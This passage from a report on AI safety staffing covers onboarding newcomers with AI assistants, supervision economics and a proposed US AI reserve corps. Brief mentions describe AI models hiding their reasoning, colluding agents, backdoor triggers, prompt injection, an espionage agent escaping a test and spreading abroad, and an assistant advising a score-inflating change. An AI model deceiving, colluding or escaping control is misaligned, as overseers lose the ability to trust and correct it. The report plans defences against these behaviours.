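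These figures show what people could do with the assistant, which isn't the same as what they had learned, so the researchers looked at times when the software failed. During these failures, staff who had used the assistant for a month were hardly faster than before they got it, but those who had used it for three months were clearly faster. The improvement came from people who had followed its suggestions closely. The estimates are rough because failures were rare and may have coincided with unusual chats, but they suggest lasting learning.

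The evidence about colleagues' time is less direct, because the researchers had no data on how often managers stepped in. Customers asked to speak to a manager in about 6% of chats before the assistant was introduced, and these requests then fell by almost a quarter.

### Programmers who already know their code

METR has run two trials of whether AI speeds up experienced programmers. In the first, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, yet the developers believed afterwards that it had saved them 20% of their time. A surge team therefore shouldn't rely on asking newcomers whether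 their assistant makes them faster.

The second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones. Neither result rules out a small slowdown. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and others held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

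AI was therefore probably saving experienced programmers some time by early 2026, and later models very likely save them more. But neither trial included people new to a project or measured what anyone learned.

### Learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested learning directly. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used it before. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

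People who had used the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to Anthropic, which employs Tamkin. Those who used the assistant weren't significantly faster either. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need when they check an AI's work. Participants without the assistant typically ran into three errors and had to fix them, while those with it typically ran into one.

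More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years. In this respect they resembled the engineers in a surge, who would know how to program but not how the safety team's tools work. The group without AI did better at every level of experience.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
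|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

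The groups are very small, and people chose how to use the assistant, so better programmers may have asked better questions. Still, asking for explanations seems worth trying, since it added only a few minutes.

The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants' only incentive to learn Trio was a flat payment of $150. Two months of real work might have a different effect. Later models can explain code better, but they can also do the whole task, which leaves the user less to think about. Shen and Tamkin expect such tools to reduce learning further.

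*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar experiment with logic puzzles. People worked alone, then with simulated AI help on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last stage, though some may have asked because they were already struggling. People also asked more often when help was cheaper. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that experiments have repeatedly found better performance with AI but unchanged or weaker skills without it. The results vary a lot with how people use the AI, which may be why the customer service staff did learn, since they could try a suggestion and see at once how the customer reacted.

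### New employees and newcomers to open source

AI can help new programmers get started. A common measure of this is the time until their first pull request, a proposed change to shared code that a colleague reviews. *EngThrive* (2026) reports that an assistant called FirstMate cut this time by 65%. It set up software, found documents and helped new employees find their way around the code, tasks that had previously delayed them for days or weeks.

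A very easy first task also helped. One organisation of about 4,000 developers gave some new employees a trivial first change, which they submitted 30% sooner. Over their first year, they made 23% more pull requests than a control group. Interviews suggested that the first change mattered because it taught them the team's tools, processes and vocabulary.

Two studies of experts' time had conflicting results. For *LACY*, Kara, İsmail and colleagues (2026) worked with Beko, a home appliance manufacturer, where two experts each reported spending 20 to 40 hours on every new colleague. In the researchers' system, an expert chooses what to explain, Gemini 2.5 Flash (a 2025 model) drafts a guided tour of the code, and the expert corrects it. Five developers, three of them new employees, used an expert's tour for one part of an old payments program and a tour written entirely by AI for another.

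Participants scored 83% on a quiz after the expert's tour and 57% after the AI's. But when a second expert rated their spoken explanations without knowing which tour they had followed, the scores were 79% and 76.8% respectively. The first expert had prepared the quizzes as well as the guided tours, so the quiz may have favoured people who had followed that expert's tour. Both experts had the impression that making a tour took less time than explaining the code in meetings.

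*Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that AI often increased the time experts spent on Google Summer of Code, which pays newcomers to work on open-source projects with a mentor. The researchers read the mentors' mailing list from November 2022 to March 2026 and interviewed 15 mentors and organisers, so their findings cover several generations of models. Newcomers could produce code more easily, but mentors could no longer tell from the code what its author understood. One mentor described contributors submitting changes of 5,000 lines and expecting a review within two days. Another estimated that reviews took 20% to 30% longer when a contributor said they had used AI. One organisation left the programme because it couldn't keep up.

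Mentors who are unhappy with AI may be more likely to write to a mailing list, but the interviews included several who liked it. AI also saved some of them time on summaries and first checks. The difference from Beko probably arose because a Beko expert could correct one tour and give it to many learners, whereas the mentors had to check each newcomer's code separately.

### Why novices can gain most and still need experts

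The hiring managers and researchers whom MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 thought senior engineers used AI coding tools far better than juniors did. They said experienced engineers notice when an AI has designed code badly and tell it what to change. Juniors often accept the code, and somebody later has to rewrite it.

This seems to contradict the evidence, including evidence on programmers, that novices gain most. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. AI raised output by 26% on average, mostly among junior developers. The trial dates from 2024 or earlier, when the tool suggested code for people to accept. It measured output partly by counting pull requests, so code that someone had to rewrite six months later would still have counted.

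Novices can also improve the most with AI and still do worse than experts. Kara and colleagues cite research in which experienced contributors using AI gave expert-level insights 70% of the time, compared with 48% for less experienced ones. That fits the interviewees' impression that experienced people use AI better, but it doesn't show which group improved more by using it.

The customer service assistant also had an unusual advantage, because its developers had trained it on recorded conversations and given extra weight to those of the best staff. It could therefore pass on habits that nobody had written down. It saved the most time on moderately rare problems, which staff had seldom handled but the recordings still covered. When it had too little data on a subject, it made no suggestion.

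Safety teams have few records that explain their decisions. An AI assistant can read a team's code and public manuals, but it can't determine why the team excluded nine questions from a test unless someone recorded the reason. It may still give advice without that information. For example, if a newcomer asks how to fix a model's low score, the assistant might recommend giving the model more attempts at each question. The score would rise and the program would run without errors. An experienced evaluator would see that the result can no longer be compared with last month's, but the newcomer might not.

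Later models should make fewer mistakes and pass on more of what a team has recorded. In one of Liang's simulations, where 30% of decisions were novel, a more capable agent that corrected many of its own errors cut the effort of directing it from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision. Someone still has to explain the unusual decisions and check the work, and better models may make the remaining errors harder for a novice to notice. Even if an agent can do a research task alone, the newcomer who uses it has to learn enough to judge the result.

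### Bringing a newcomer into a safety codebase

A sensible approach is to let newcomers use an assistant to find their way around and do the work, but have them demonstrate their understanding without its help. For example, if six experienced programmers join a team that maintains evaluation software, their first week could have four steps.

To prepare a guided reading, an expert spends 45 minutes before the newcomers arrive recording a tour of the code, following one test question from start to score. An AI model turns the recording into written steps, and the expert spends an hour correcting them and adding reasons, such as why the team excluded the nine questions. On the first day, the newcomers read the tour beside the code. They guess what each part does before asking an AI assistant, and save questions about the team's decisions for a half-hour meeting with the expert. To protect private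 test questions, they should use only an assistant the team has approved.

On the second day, each newcomer corrects something trivial, such as a label in a report, and submits the correction in the usual way. The assistant can help them install the software. The newcomer then spends a day or two on a small but real fault, such as a scorer that rejects "1,000" when the stored answer is "1000". They can ask the assistant how the scorer works, but should try to repair it before asking for code. If the assistant writes the repair, the newcomer asks about it until they can explain every line.

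The newcomer then spends 15 minutes explaining to the expert, without the assistant, what was wrong, why the repair works and how they tested it. The expert asks what the scorer would now do with "1.000", which means one thousand in some countries and one in others. The expert also plants a fault in a copy of the code for the newcomer to find.

This conversation should be live, since one Google Summer of Code mentor who asked contributors why they had made a change got AI-generated replies. In Shen and Tamkin's early trials, 25% to 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website in *When the Scaffold Stays On* and argues that two people can produce the same work with AI but learn different amounts. Yao's results suggest that supervised contests without AI can help show who has learned more.

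The expert reads and tests the change, paying most attention to whatever the newcomer found hard to explain. If the expert finds gaps, the newcomer revises the work and explains it again before starting anything larger.

If each review takes 15 minutes, the expert spends about five and a quarter hours on all six newcomers, or just over 50 minutes each. The Beko experts' 20 to 40 hours presumably covered much more than a first week, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The team can check whether the assistant is helping by recording how long each change takes, how many planted faults each newcomer finds alone, and how much of the expert's time each newcomer uses.

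### Signs of work without understanding

Some newcomers will produce working code without understanding it. The table lists signs that this may be happening, along with more innocent explanations.

| Sign | Another possible reason | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| They can't say why they chose a method | Nerves, or difficulty with the language | Have them demonstrate it on a copy of the code |
| They submit far more code than the task needs | An unclear brief | Ask which lines the task requires |
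| They paste every error into the assistant until the errors stop | A confusing error message | Ask what caused the last one |
| They stop work when the assistant is unavailable | They need it only for setting up software | Give them a small repair to do by hand |
| They never ask a question or report a failure | Reluctance to interrupt | Ask what surprised them that day |

Silence is especially easy to mistake for understanding. Four of the five learners at Beko said they were reluctant to interrupt colleagues, and four said they didn't know what to ask. Polished work is no better evidence of understanding. One Google Summer of Code mentor chose an applicant whose proposal looked correct, then found they couldn't use Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code.

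Trying to prove that AI wrote something is usually a waste of an expert's time. Emoji in the code or outdated components may justify a closer look, but people can produce those too. Xing and colleagues recommend requiring contributors to understand their work, however they produced it. An expert can check this by asking the newcomer to explain the work, and can teach them whatever they don't understand in the same conversation.

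## Assigning and supervising the first weeks of work

A 15-minute conversation with one newcomer costs an expert very little, but a hundred of them take 25 hours. Someone therefore has to decide which volunteers to start first and what to give them. It helps to estimate how much useful work a newcomer will do and subtract the value of the expert time they use:

net value = a(1 − e)(T − R) × 40 − w[sR + m(T − R)]

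The answer is in hours of an experienced worker's output. *T* is the number of weeks available, *R* is the ramp-up time in weeks, and 40 is the number of hours in a working week. After ramp-up, the newcomer produces a fraction *a* of what an experienced worker would, and someone has to redo a fraction *e* of that work. Experts give *s* hours of help a week during ramp-up and *m* hours a week afterwards. Each expert hour is worth *w* hours of an experienced worker's time.

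The formula and the numbers below are this report's own illustrations. The formula is slightly too pessimistic because it ignores anything the newcomer produces during ramp-up, but it also leaves out the harm from mistakes that nobody catches, which makes it too optimistic.

### Two newcomers over eight weeks

In both cases below, T is 8, w is 2, s is 10 and m is 3.

| | Evaluation work | Original research |
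|---|---|---|
| Ramp-up time (R) | 1 week | 6 weeks |
| Output compared with an experienced worker (a) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Share of work redone (e) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Useful work | 126 hours | 17 hours |
| Value of expert help | 62 hours | 132 hours |
| Net value | +64 hours | −115 hours |

The evaluation result depends on a short ramp-up. If the newcomer needed three weeks instead of one, the net value would fall to zero. It would also fall to about zero if someone had to redo 56% of the work, or if an expert hour were worth four ordinary hours, as it plausibly is in the last week before a release.

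Even with better work, a newcomer doing research can't break even within eight weeks. One who matched an experienced researcher from week seven would produce only 80 hours of work for 132 hours' worth of help. If the newcomer never improved after ramp-up, the loss would still be 103 hours after 13 weeks, which is close to the longer wait that Amodei proposed, and breaking even would take 56 weeks. But people do improve, and with an output of 0.6 and 15% of the work redone, the newcomer would break even after a little over 14 weeks.

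These figures weight every hour of research equally, so they would understate the contribution of a newcomer who had one excellent idea. They also leave out the work a newcomer does after the window closes, which is the main reason to train researchers in ordinary times.

### How many people can start

Suppose ten experienced supervisors each set aside 15 hours a week, 150 hours in total, and all the newcomers do evaluation work, with the supervision times given above. Fifteen people can start in the first week, at ten hours of supervision each. In the second week those fifteen need 45 hours, which leaves enough time for ten more to start.

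| Week | Hours for people already working | New starters | Total started | Net value of each new starter by the end of week eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 15 | +64 hours |
| 2 | 45 | 10 | 25 | +52 hours |
| 3 | 75 | 7 | 32 | +40 hours |
| 4 | 96 | 5 | 37 | +28 hours |
| 5 | 111 | 3 | 40 | +16 hours |
| 6 | 120 | 3 | 43 | +4 hours |
| 7 | 129 | 2 | 45 | −8 hours |
| 8 | 135 | 1 | 46 | −20 hours |

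By week eight, 46 of the hundred volunteers have started. No more than 50 can start, however long the surge lasts, because 50 people at three hours each would take up all the supervisors' time. The team should stop adding people after week six, since later starters are a net loss. About three-quarters of the total gain comes from the 25 people who start in the first two weeks. The team therefore gains more from volunteers who can start on Monday than from slightly better ones who need a month's notice.

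Halving the help each person needs in their first week, perhaps by teaching them in groups, would let 30 people start at once but leave the ceiling at 50. Reducing the later help from three hours a week to one would raise the ceiling to 150, and 84 people could start by week eight.

Three hours a week is a reasonable guess for the time it takes to supervise a newcomer. Räuker and Futerman describe the 2023 ERA Fellowship in Cambridge, where each researcher had a mentor who knew the subject and a research manager who kept the project on track. The manager met each fellow for an hour a week and spent half an hour preparing. Feedback, discussions of ideas and informal chats took up to three more hours, so the total was between 1.5 and 4.5 hours, not counting the mentor's time. For MATS fellows at the Alignment Research Center, two or three hours a week with a mentor is fairly common, according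 to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

The supervisors also have to keep those 15 hours free. Räuker and Futerman warn that new managers often try to fit management in between their other commitments. A survey of MATS alumni by utilistrutil found that the mentors who provided less value generally had very little time or less mentoring experience.

### Managers from outside the field

Much of the weekly help doesn't require an expert. A manager can ask what is holding someone up, find out who can answer a question and notice that a deadline is unrealistic. One ERA fellow planned to use code from a software library, but the code turned out not to exist. Someone who had never trained a model could have caught that by asking to see the code.

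80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) reports that research managers are hard to find, partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do the research themselves. It suggests that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can do the job well without being great researchers. Research managers at MATS, however, write that friendliness isn't enough without a technical background, and that many of them have advanced degrees in subjects such as physics or computer science.

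The two accounts are compatible if the manager has worked with technical people and an expert answers the research questions. The head of a software team at a bank would therefore be a better manager here than an executive coach. Most ERA fellows found it more useful to discuss the substance of their research with their mentor than with their manager, which also supports splitting the two roles.

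It is less clear how soon an outside manager would be useful. One reader of *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* doubted that even a senior professional could learn enough about the field within weeks without a lot of individual mentoring. In a surge, that mentoring would come out of the same 150 hours. Five managers who each needed ten hours of help in the first week would leave room for only ten other newcomers, so it would be better for the managers to start a week early if possible.

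A MATS research manager looks after about six fellows, and a senior manager leads three or four research managers. One research manager for six fellows is close to yams's rough ratio of one manager to five Iterators. At the MATS ratio, the 25 people working in week two would need four or five research managers, and the 43 in week six would need seven or eight. Managers can cover more people if they do less for each. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* describes three-month jobs in which one manager supports five groups, each with a mentor and three or four junior researchers.

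The organisations that MATS interviewed in 2024 strongly needed managers once they reached around 20 employees, and a surge team with ten supervisors would pass that size in its first week. Some of those organisations found that people with a strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise, so they looked mainly for people who worked well with others. That preference seems right for a team lead who has to carry out someone else's plan.

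Fellows at MATS estimated that research management helped them get 18% more done. With six fellows to a manager, that is slightly more than one extra fellow's work. A manager who reports the figure considers it plausible but not obviously right. In an earlier cohort, the median fellow and the median mentor each reported a 10% gain, according to MATS, which would make a manager worth about 0.6 of a fellow plus whatever the mentors gained. Programmers in a METR study were badly wrong about how much AI had sped them up, so these estimates may be wrong too. The stronger reason to use managers in a surge is that they free up expert hours, which limit how many people can start.

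### Trials, work packages and pairs

Some organisations told MATS in late 2025 that they would like four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates as a full fellowship does. Four weeks is half of this window, and a volunteer who began useful training only in week five would add 16 hours instead of 64. A surge team could instead run a two- or three-day trial with real tasks, so that the work isn't wasted. An expert who spent half an hour reviewing each of the first 15 people's results would need seven and a half hours. The expert could leave a mistake in the answer key to see who reports it.

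Each task should come as a written work package that takes between half a day and two days, so that nobody spends a week on a misunderstanding. A package could answer the six questions ERA's managers used to plan projects: who should be involved, what success looks like, when the work is due, where to get help, why it matters and how to approach it. For example, a package might ask an engineer to run 200 medical questions on a new model by Thursday noon, using the settings in an attached file, because the results will determine which answers the doctors review on Friday. It would also tell the engineer to compare the first ten scores with stored ones, ask a named evaluator about any difference, and stop if the run costs more than $200.

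Newcomers working in pairs can ask each other many of their questions before going to an expert. Among the MATS alumni surveyed, 82% called their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. This supports working near other learners, though not specifically in pairs. Some MATS projects also hold short daily meetings without the mentor. If pairing reduced the expert help each person needed from three hours a week to two, the maximum number of newcomers would rise from 50 to 75.

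Two newcomers can also convince each other of the same mistake. Partners with different backgrounds, such as an engineer and a nurse, are less likely to do so. When the package calls for two independent judgements, each partner should write down an answer before they talk.

### Access in steps

Newcomers don't need full access to begin, and giving it gradually lets the team learn whom it can trust. The steps might look like this:

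| What the newcomer can use | What has to happen first |
|---|---|
| Public models and made-up logs | Nothing, so they can start on day one |
| An unreleased model's answers and private test questions | An identity check, signed confidentiality terms and a successful trial |
| Logs of finished runs and the model's next-word probabilities | A background check and two weeks of work within the rules |
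| Live systems and users' conversations | A task that requires them, with a member of staff present |

The model's weights aren't in the table because a newcomer can practise on models whose weights are public. Permissions should expire when a package ends, so the team doesn't have to remember to revoke them. This caution will make some people wait, but the team can reduce the waiting by starting every background check on the first day, including for people who may never need one.

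### When to stop

Work should stop immediately if, for example, an agent contacts an outside computer or a labeller becomes distressed. Any newcomer should be able to stop a run without asking permission, and nobody should blame them for a false alarm.

Deciding when to stop helping a slow learner is harder. Suppose an evaluation newcomer still needs ten hours of help a week at the end of week two. The expert can't recover the hours already spent, so only the remaining six weeks matter. If the newcomer needs one more week of full help, they will add a net 40 hours by the end. Two more weeks would reduce that to 8, and three would mean a net loss of 24. A replacement who started that week and learned at the normal speed would also add 40. The supervisor should therefore keep helping only if they expect the newcomer to be ready within about a week, and otherwise offer them a simpler job. Setting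 the date for this decision in advance makes the conversation less personal.

### Caution and unfilled posts

AI safety organisations tend to hire cautiously, with good reason. MATS surveyed its winter 2023–24 mentors and found that, for 95% of them, an additional fellow would have taken time from their own projects. MATS also believes that a small number of people account for most of its impact, so it would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one. The organisations it interviewed in 2025 said that a senior researcher can mentor only a few people well.

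*Don't grow your org fast* argues that as organisations expand, leaders lose sight of what is going on and staff spend more time on coordination. Adding 46 newcomers to a team of ten supervisors raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 1,540. Short contracts don't remove this extra work. *AI safety should hire more freelancers for generalist work* points out that full vetting isn't worthwhile for a brief project, but if the work is poor, someone still has to notice and find another person to do it.

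One reason to hire faster is that leaving a post empty also does harm, although nobody gets blamed for it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. An older article, *There should be more AI safety orgs*, describes a hiring round where far more candidates met a reasonable standard than the organisation could hire. *Why it’s so hard to get experienced senior managers for EA* criticises organisations short of senior managers for often considering only people already in effective altruism, the philanthropic movement from which much of the field grew.

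Important posts can stay empty for reasons unrelated to caution. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the European Union's main AI regulator had not yet hired a head for its safety unit, and attributed this to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to represent the member states. This doesn't show that a less careful choice would have been better.

The formula suggests that a team can be less cautious about whom it takes on if it can correct mistakes quickly. Suppose an unsuitable newcomer produces nothing useful and takes ten expert hours a week. If the team keeps that person for all eight weeks, it loses 160 hours, so about 71% of newcomers must succeed for the hiring to be worthwhile. If it moves them to other work after two weeks, it loses 40 hours and only 38% need to succeed. With a 70% success rate and a two-week limit, each newcomer adds 33 hours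 on average, compared with 16 under a four-week selection process that never made a mistake.

Quick hiring is reasonable for tasks that are easy to delegate and have a good check, as long as the team actually moves people who aren't coping. Hiring team leads quickly is much riskier, because a bad lead can waste six other people's time before anyone notices. A bad hire with access to model weights or a say in whether to release a model could do far more harm than wasting time, so it is safer to leave those posts empty for a few weeks or borrow someone the experts already know.

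## Building a reserve pool in advance

Ten supervisors can get only about 15 newcomers started in the first week if they have to explain everything then. The main reason to build a reserve pool is that they could start far more if the newcomers had learned the tools, signed the forms and tried the work months earlier.

### The experts an American reserve would call up

The most detailed plan for such a pool is *Building AI Surge Capacity*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published in November 2025 with the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) and Cambridge ERA, the organisation behind the ERA Fellowship. It describes how the US government could bring in outside experts within days or weeks of a national security crisis involving AI, and sorts these experts into eight categories.

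| Category | Example of the work in a crisis |
|---|---|
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Finding out why a model hid its reasoning |
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Measuring what a stolen model could help a criminal do |
| Multi-agent interactions and safety | Stopping several AI agents from colluding |
| Engineering and hardware | Tracking a model's use of computing power and shutting it down safely |
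| Adversarial defence | Removing a hidden trigger that an attacker put in a model |
| Application-layer security | Blocking prompt injection |
| Data integrity and forensics | Tracing the source of corrupted training data |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Checking a model's security against official standards |

An appendix adds a ninth, security engineering, which includes storing model weights safely.

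Different crises need different mixtures of these people. In one of the plan's seven scenarios, hackers steal the weights of a model that is good at biological design and put them online. The government would mainly need evaluators and experts in adversarial defence. In another scenario, an AI agent built for espionage escapes during a test and spreads to computers abroad. The response would need people from four of the categories. Nobody knows which crisis will come, so the plan favours a flexible pool over a team built for one scenario.

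### Why hiring during a crisis takes too long

Federal agencies have three main ways to hire outside experts without a full competition. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities and nonprofits can lend staff to an agency, but companies can't. An agency can also appoint an expert or consultant from anywhere, as long as that person doesn't do the work of its regular staff. Schedule A, a set of exemptions from competitive hiring, allows a wider range of work, but the government has to pay the whole salary.

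According to the plan's summary, even these routes routinely take three to six months. That figure best fits the loans, which average three to six months and can take a year. Schedule A typically takes weeks or months, and its exemption for critical needs might be faster. Still, a three-month delay would use up all of a 60-day wait and practically all of a 90-day one.

Security clearances can take longer than hiring. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes six months to more than a year. Interim clearances can save several months, but some agencies let their holders do very little. Foreign citizens can't get a clearance, which excludes many researchers at the leading AI companies. Cannabis use in the past year often disqualifies an applicant, even in states where it is legal. Once cleared, a new arrival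 may wait a few more weeks for a building pass, a computer and an account.

Agencies can reduce conflicts of interest from company shares by appointing the shareholders as special government employees, a status for people who serve no more than 130 days a year. The status relaxes some conflict-of-interest rules and lets their usual employer keep paying them. The limit is more than enough for a single crisis, but two 90-day waits in a year would use about 128 working days and leave almost no time for training.

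### A reserve corps and experts on retainer

The Institute for Law & AI and its partners recommend creating a National AI Reserve Corps and making greater use of contracts, which would let the government finish most of the paperwork before a crisis. They also recommend that agencies list the AI security experts they already employ, speed up clearances and train hiring staff to judge technical candidates, and that Congress make it easier to hire from companies.

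Members of the corps would keep their ordinary jobs and have pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. A permanent office would recruit them, obtain their security clearances and run exercises, perhaps twice a year and close to large AI conferences that many of them already attend. Former officials warned that civilian reservists who never train together get confused about who is in charge. The plan describes the corps as the only one of the six measures that might be enough by itself.

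It doesn't settle which agency should run the corps. The White House has prestige but little capacity to run operations. The Department of Homeland Security has experience of emergencies, but several researchers at leading AI companies said they would be less likely to join a programme it sponsored.

Contracts can also keep experts on call. Under a "zero-hour" contract, an expert already has a clearance and a pass, stays available, and bills only for hours worked. The federal disaster agency, FEMA, signs contracts for goods and services before disasters happen. An agency could also sign a framework contract with several companies and order work from them as needed. That takes months to set up, and each order then takes several weeks to two months, so zero-hour contracts with individuals would suit a 60-day wait better. A consultancy that had already passed a trial task could be useful if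 its order was ready to sign. With either arrangement, the agency needs enough knowledgeable staff of its own to judge the contractors' advice.

### What the United States had done by December 2026

The United States had started building a reserve by December 2026, but it wasn't ready. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave OPM, the government's personnel office, until 3 October to begin work on an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of people from outside government. The planned reserve closely resembles the proposed corps, though the memorandum doesn't mention the proposal. OPM only had to "initiate efforts" by the deadline, so it could comply without recruiting anyone.

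Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* criticises the reserve for having no dedicated funding and no law to protect it from the next president. The group wants Congress to write a reserve of experts with security clearances into the annual defence bill. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) proposed a related "Tech Force Reserve" in March. The Pentagon's "War Force", described in Tucker's *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (2026), takes young recruits for two years, so it isn't an on-call reserve.

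On 1 December, OPM accidentally published a draft recruitment site and quickly took it down. *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026) summarises The Washington Sun's account of the site. Volunteers would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies. They would need US citizenship and a security clearance, and officials were still working on the conflict-of-interest rules. OPM had evidently done some work, but two months after the deadline it was still drafting the page inviting people to apply.

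Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists told the Sun that the government needs more than a "band aid" of outside advisers. More than a thousand people had left its main cybersecurity agency. Reservists who arrive in an emergency need permanent staff to show them which systems matter, so a reserve can't make up for losses on that scale.

### Three groups of reservists

These American plans are for existing experts. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the reserve's members as "top non-governmental experts". That makes sense for a crisis lasting days, when there is no time to train anyone. During a wait of two or three months, however, much of the work is running tests, reading transcripts and labelling answers, and experts who did it themselves would have less time to direct others. A pool of existing experts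 would also add few people, since many would be working on the emergency anyway.

A wider pool could have three groups. The numbers below are for a surge that needs ten research leads and 50 other people. They allow for a third of the leads and just under a quarter of the others (the same share as at ARENA) to be unavailable.

| | Research leads | Specialists and engineers | Task staff |
|---|---|---|---|
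| Number in the pool | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Selection | Have led a safety project, with references from people they supervised | Half-day task in their own subject | Paid two-hour trial with a planted mistake |
| Advance training | One day on who decides what in an emergency | Two days on the tools and how to report findings | Three days on running tests, reading transcripts and labelling |
| Paperwork | Clearance, conflict-of-interest review, employer's written consent | Background check, confidentiality terms, employer's consent | Identity check, confidentiality terms, contract with guaranteed hours |
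| Practice, twice a year | Divide an unfamiliar problem into briefs | Spend half a day testing a newly released model | Spend a day on real tasks |
| Call-up | When a wait looks likely | When a lead has a question in their subject | When briefs, accounts and supervisors are ready |

Research leads need the longest preparation because they need security clearances, as might a few biologists. A first Top Secret clearance costs an agency more than $5,000, so clearing the 15 leads would cost at least $75,000 and clearing all 80 people in the pool at least $400,000. Most of the pool would never see classified material, and requiring them to get clearances would exclude good people for no benefit.

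The leads should arrive about a week before everyone else, so that they can choose the work and adapt the briefs. Specialists should come only when someone has a question for them. For example, if the worry is that a new model could help someone make a virus, the team should call the virologists but not the lawyers. Task staff should come last, in batches, because they would otherwise spend their first days waiting for accounts.

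Someone also has to decide when an emergency has begun. The pool's rules should name that person and list events that start a call-up, such as the theft of a leading model's weights or the announcement of a waiting period. A dangerous system might instead emerge gradually through many small upgrades, with no obvious event to react to, so the organisers should meet every three months to decide whether to call up the leads.

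Advance training could more than double the useful work newcomers add. Suppose 50 specialists and task staff arrive, all do evaluation work, and each needs only three hours of help a week from the first day. Under the assumptions of the earlier eight-week example, each would add 96 hours of useful work after subtracting the time spent helping them. The total would be 4,800 hours, compared with 1,960 if supervisors had to train people as they arrived.

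If advance training took ten expert hours for each of the 65 people, and each expert hour was again worth two ordinary ones, it would take the equivalent of 1,300 ordinary hours. The pool would be expected to save at least that much time if the chance of a surge before the training went out of date was 46% or higher. Teaching people in groups might halve the hours needed and lower that threshold to 23%. The calculation uses an optimistic assumption about how well the training works, but it also undervalues the pool by treating an hour in a quiet month as equal to an hour in an emergency.

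### Software, briefs, agreements and supervisors

Trained people can't do much on the first day if the test software is broken. A small permanent team should keep a working copy and run it every month on a newly released public model, so that an engineer can fix anything an update breaks soon after it happens. The team should also store the expected scores so that reservists can check that they have installed the software correctly.

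Fifty people who each finish a one-day task every day need 250 tasks in their first week. Most briefs should work for many batches of material so that nobody has to write 250 of them. A brief for reading transcripts, for example, could apply to any set of 50 transcripts. Twenty-five briefs, each used ten times, would be enough. Task staff can test the briefs on practice days, and whoever maintains them can add any information that readers had to ask for.

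The organisers should sign an access agreement with each developer before an emergency. It should specify what kind of access reservists get, how soon the accounts will open, who pays for the computing, and what the reservists may publish. If it only promised access "as appropriate", the organisers and the developer would have to negotiate all of this during the emergency. Once a year, the developer could open five accounts for an afternoon to check that the arrangement works.

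Supervisors also need to agree in advance. A plan that relies on an unnamed senior evaluator may fail because the only one is on leave or has changed jobs. Each supervisor should have a named deputy and a colleague who will take over enough of their usual work to free 15 hours a week.

Some alignment researchers think experiments on today's models are worthwhile, even though these models are poor substitutes for the dangerous ones that may come later and the exact results may not carry over. They expect researchers' time to be extremely scarce between when a company trains the first dangerous model and when it starts using it internally, so saving days then could be worth months of work now. The experiments also produce reusable software and a rough idea of which method to try first, and they show who is good at what.

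A practice project for the reserve could have the same benefits. If a lead and six reservists spent two days testing a public model for sycophancy, they would leave behind a scoring program and several tested briefs. The lead might also learn that a nurse in the group finds faulty questions faster than the programmers do, which their CVs would not have shown.

Critics reply that weak experiments can do harm, because people trust the results too much and begin an emergency confident in wrong ideas. Newcomers are probably more prone to this, since they have seen fewer results fail to hold up. The reserve should keep the software and the notes on people, but repeat any experiment on the new model before relying on the result.

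### Objections to a reserve

The best people will already have jobs, and an emergency will make their employers less willing to release them. Employers that lend staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act can recall them at any time. A reserve that lists ten Anthropic researchers may add nobody, because Anthropic would probably have put them on the same problem already. The pool's organizers should therefore count only leads whose employers have agreed in writing to release them, and recruit first from universities, nonprofits and people who have recently left the AI companies. They could also pay for temporary replacements. Task staff should be easier to get than leads, because most would come from employers not involved in the emergency. Doctors are an exception if the emergency involves a disease, which is a reason to include some who are retired or work in research.

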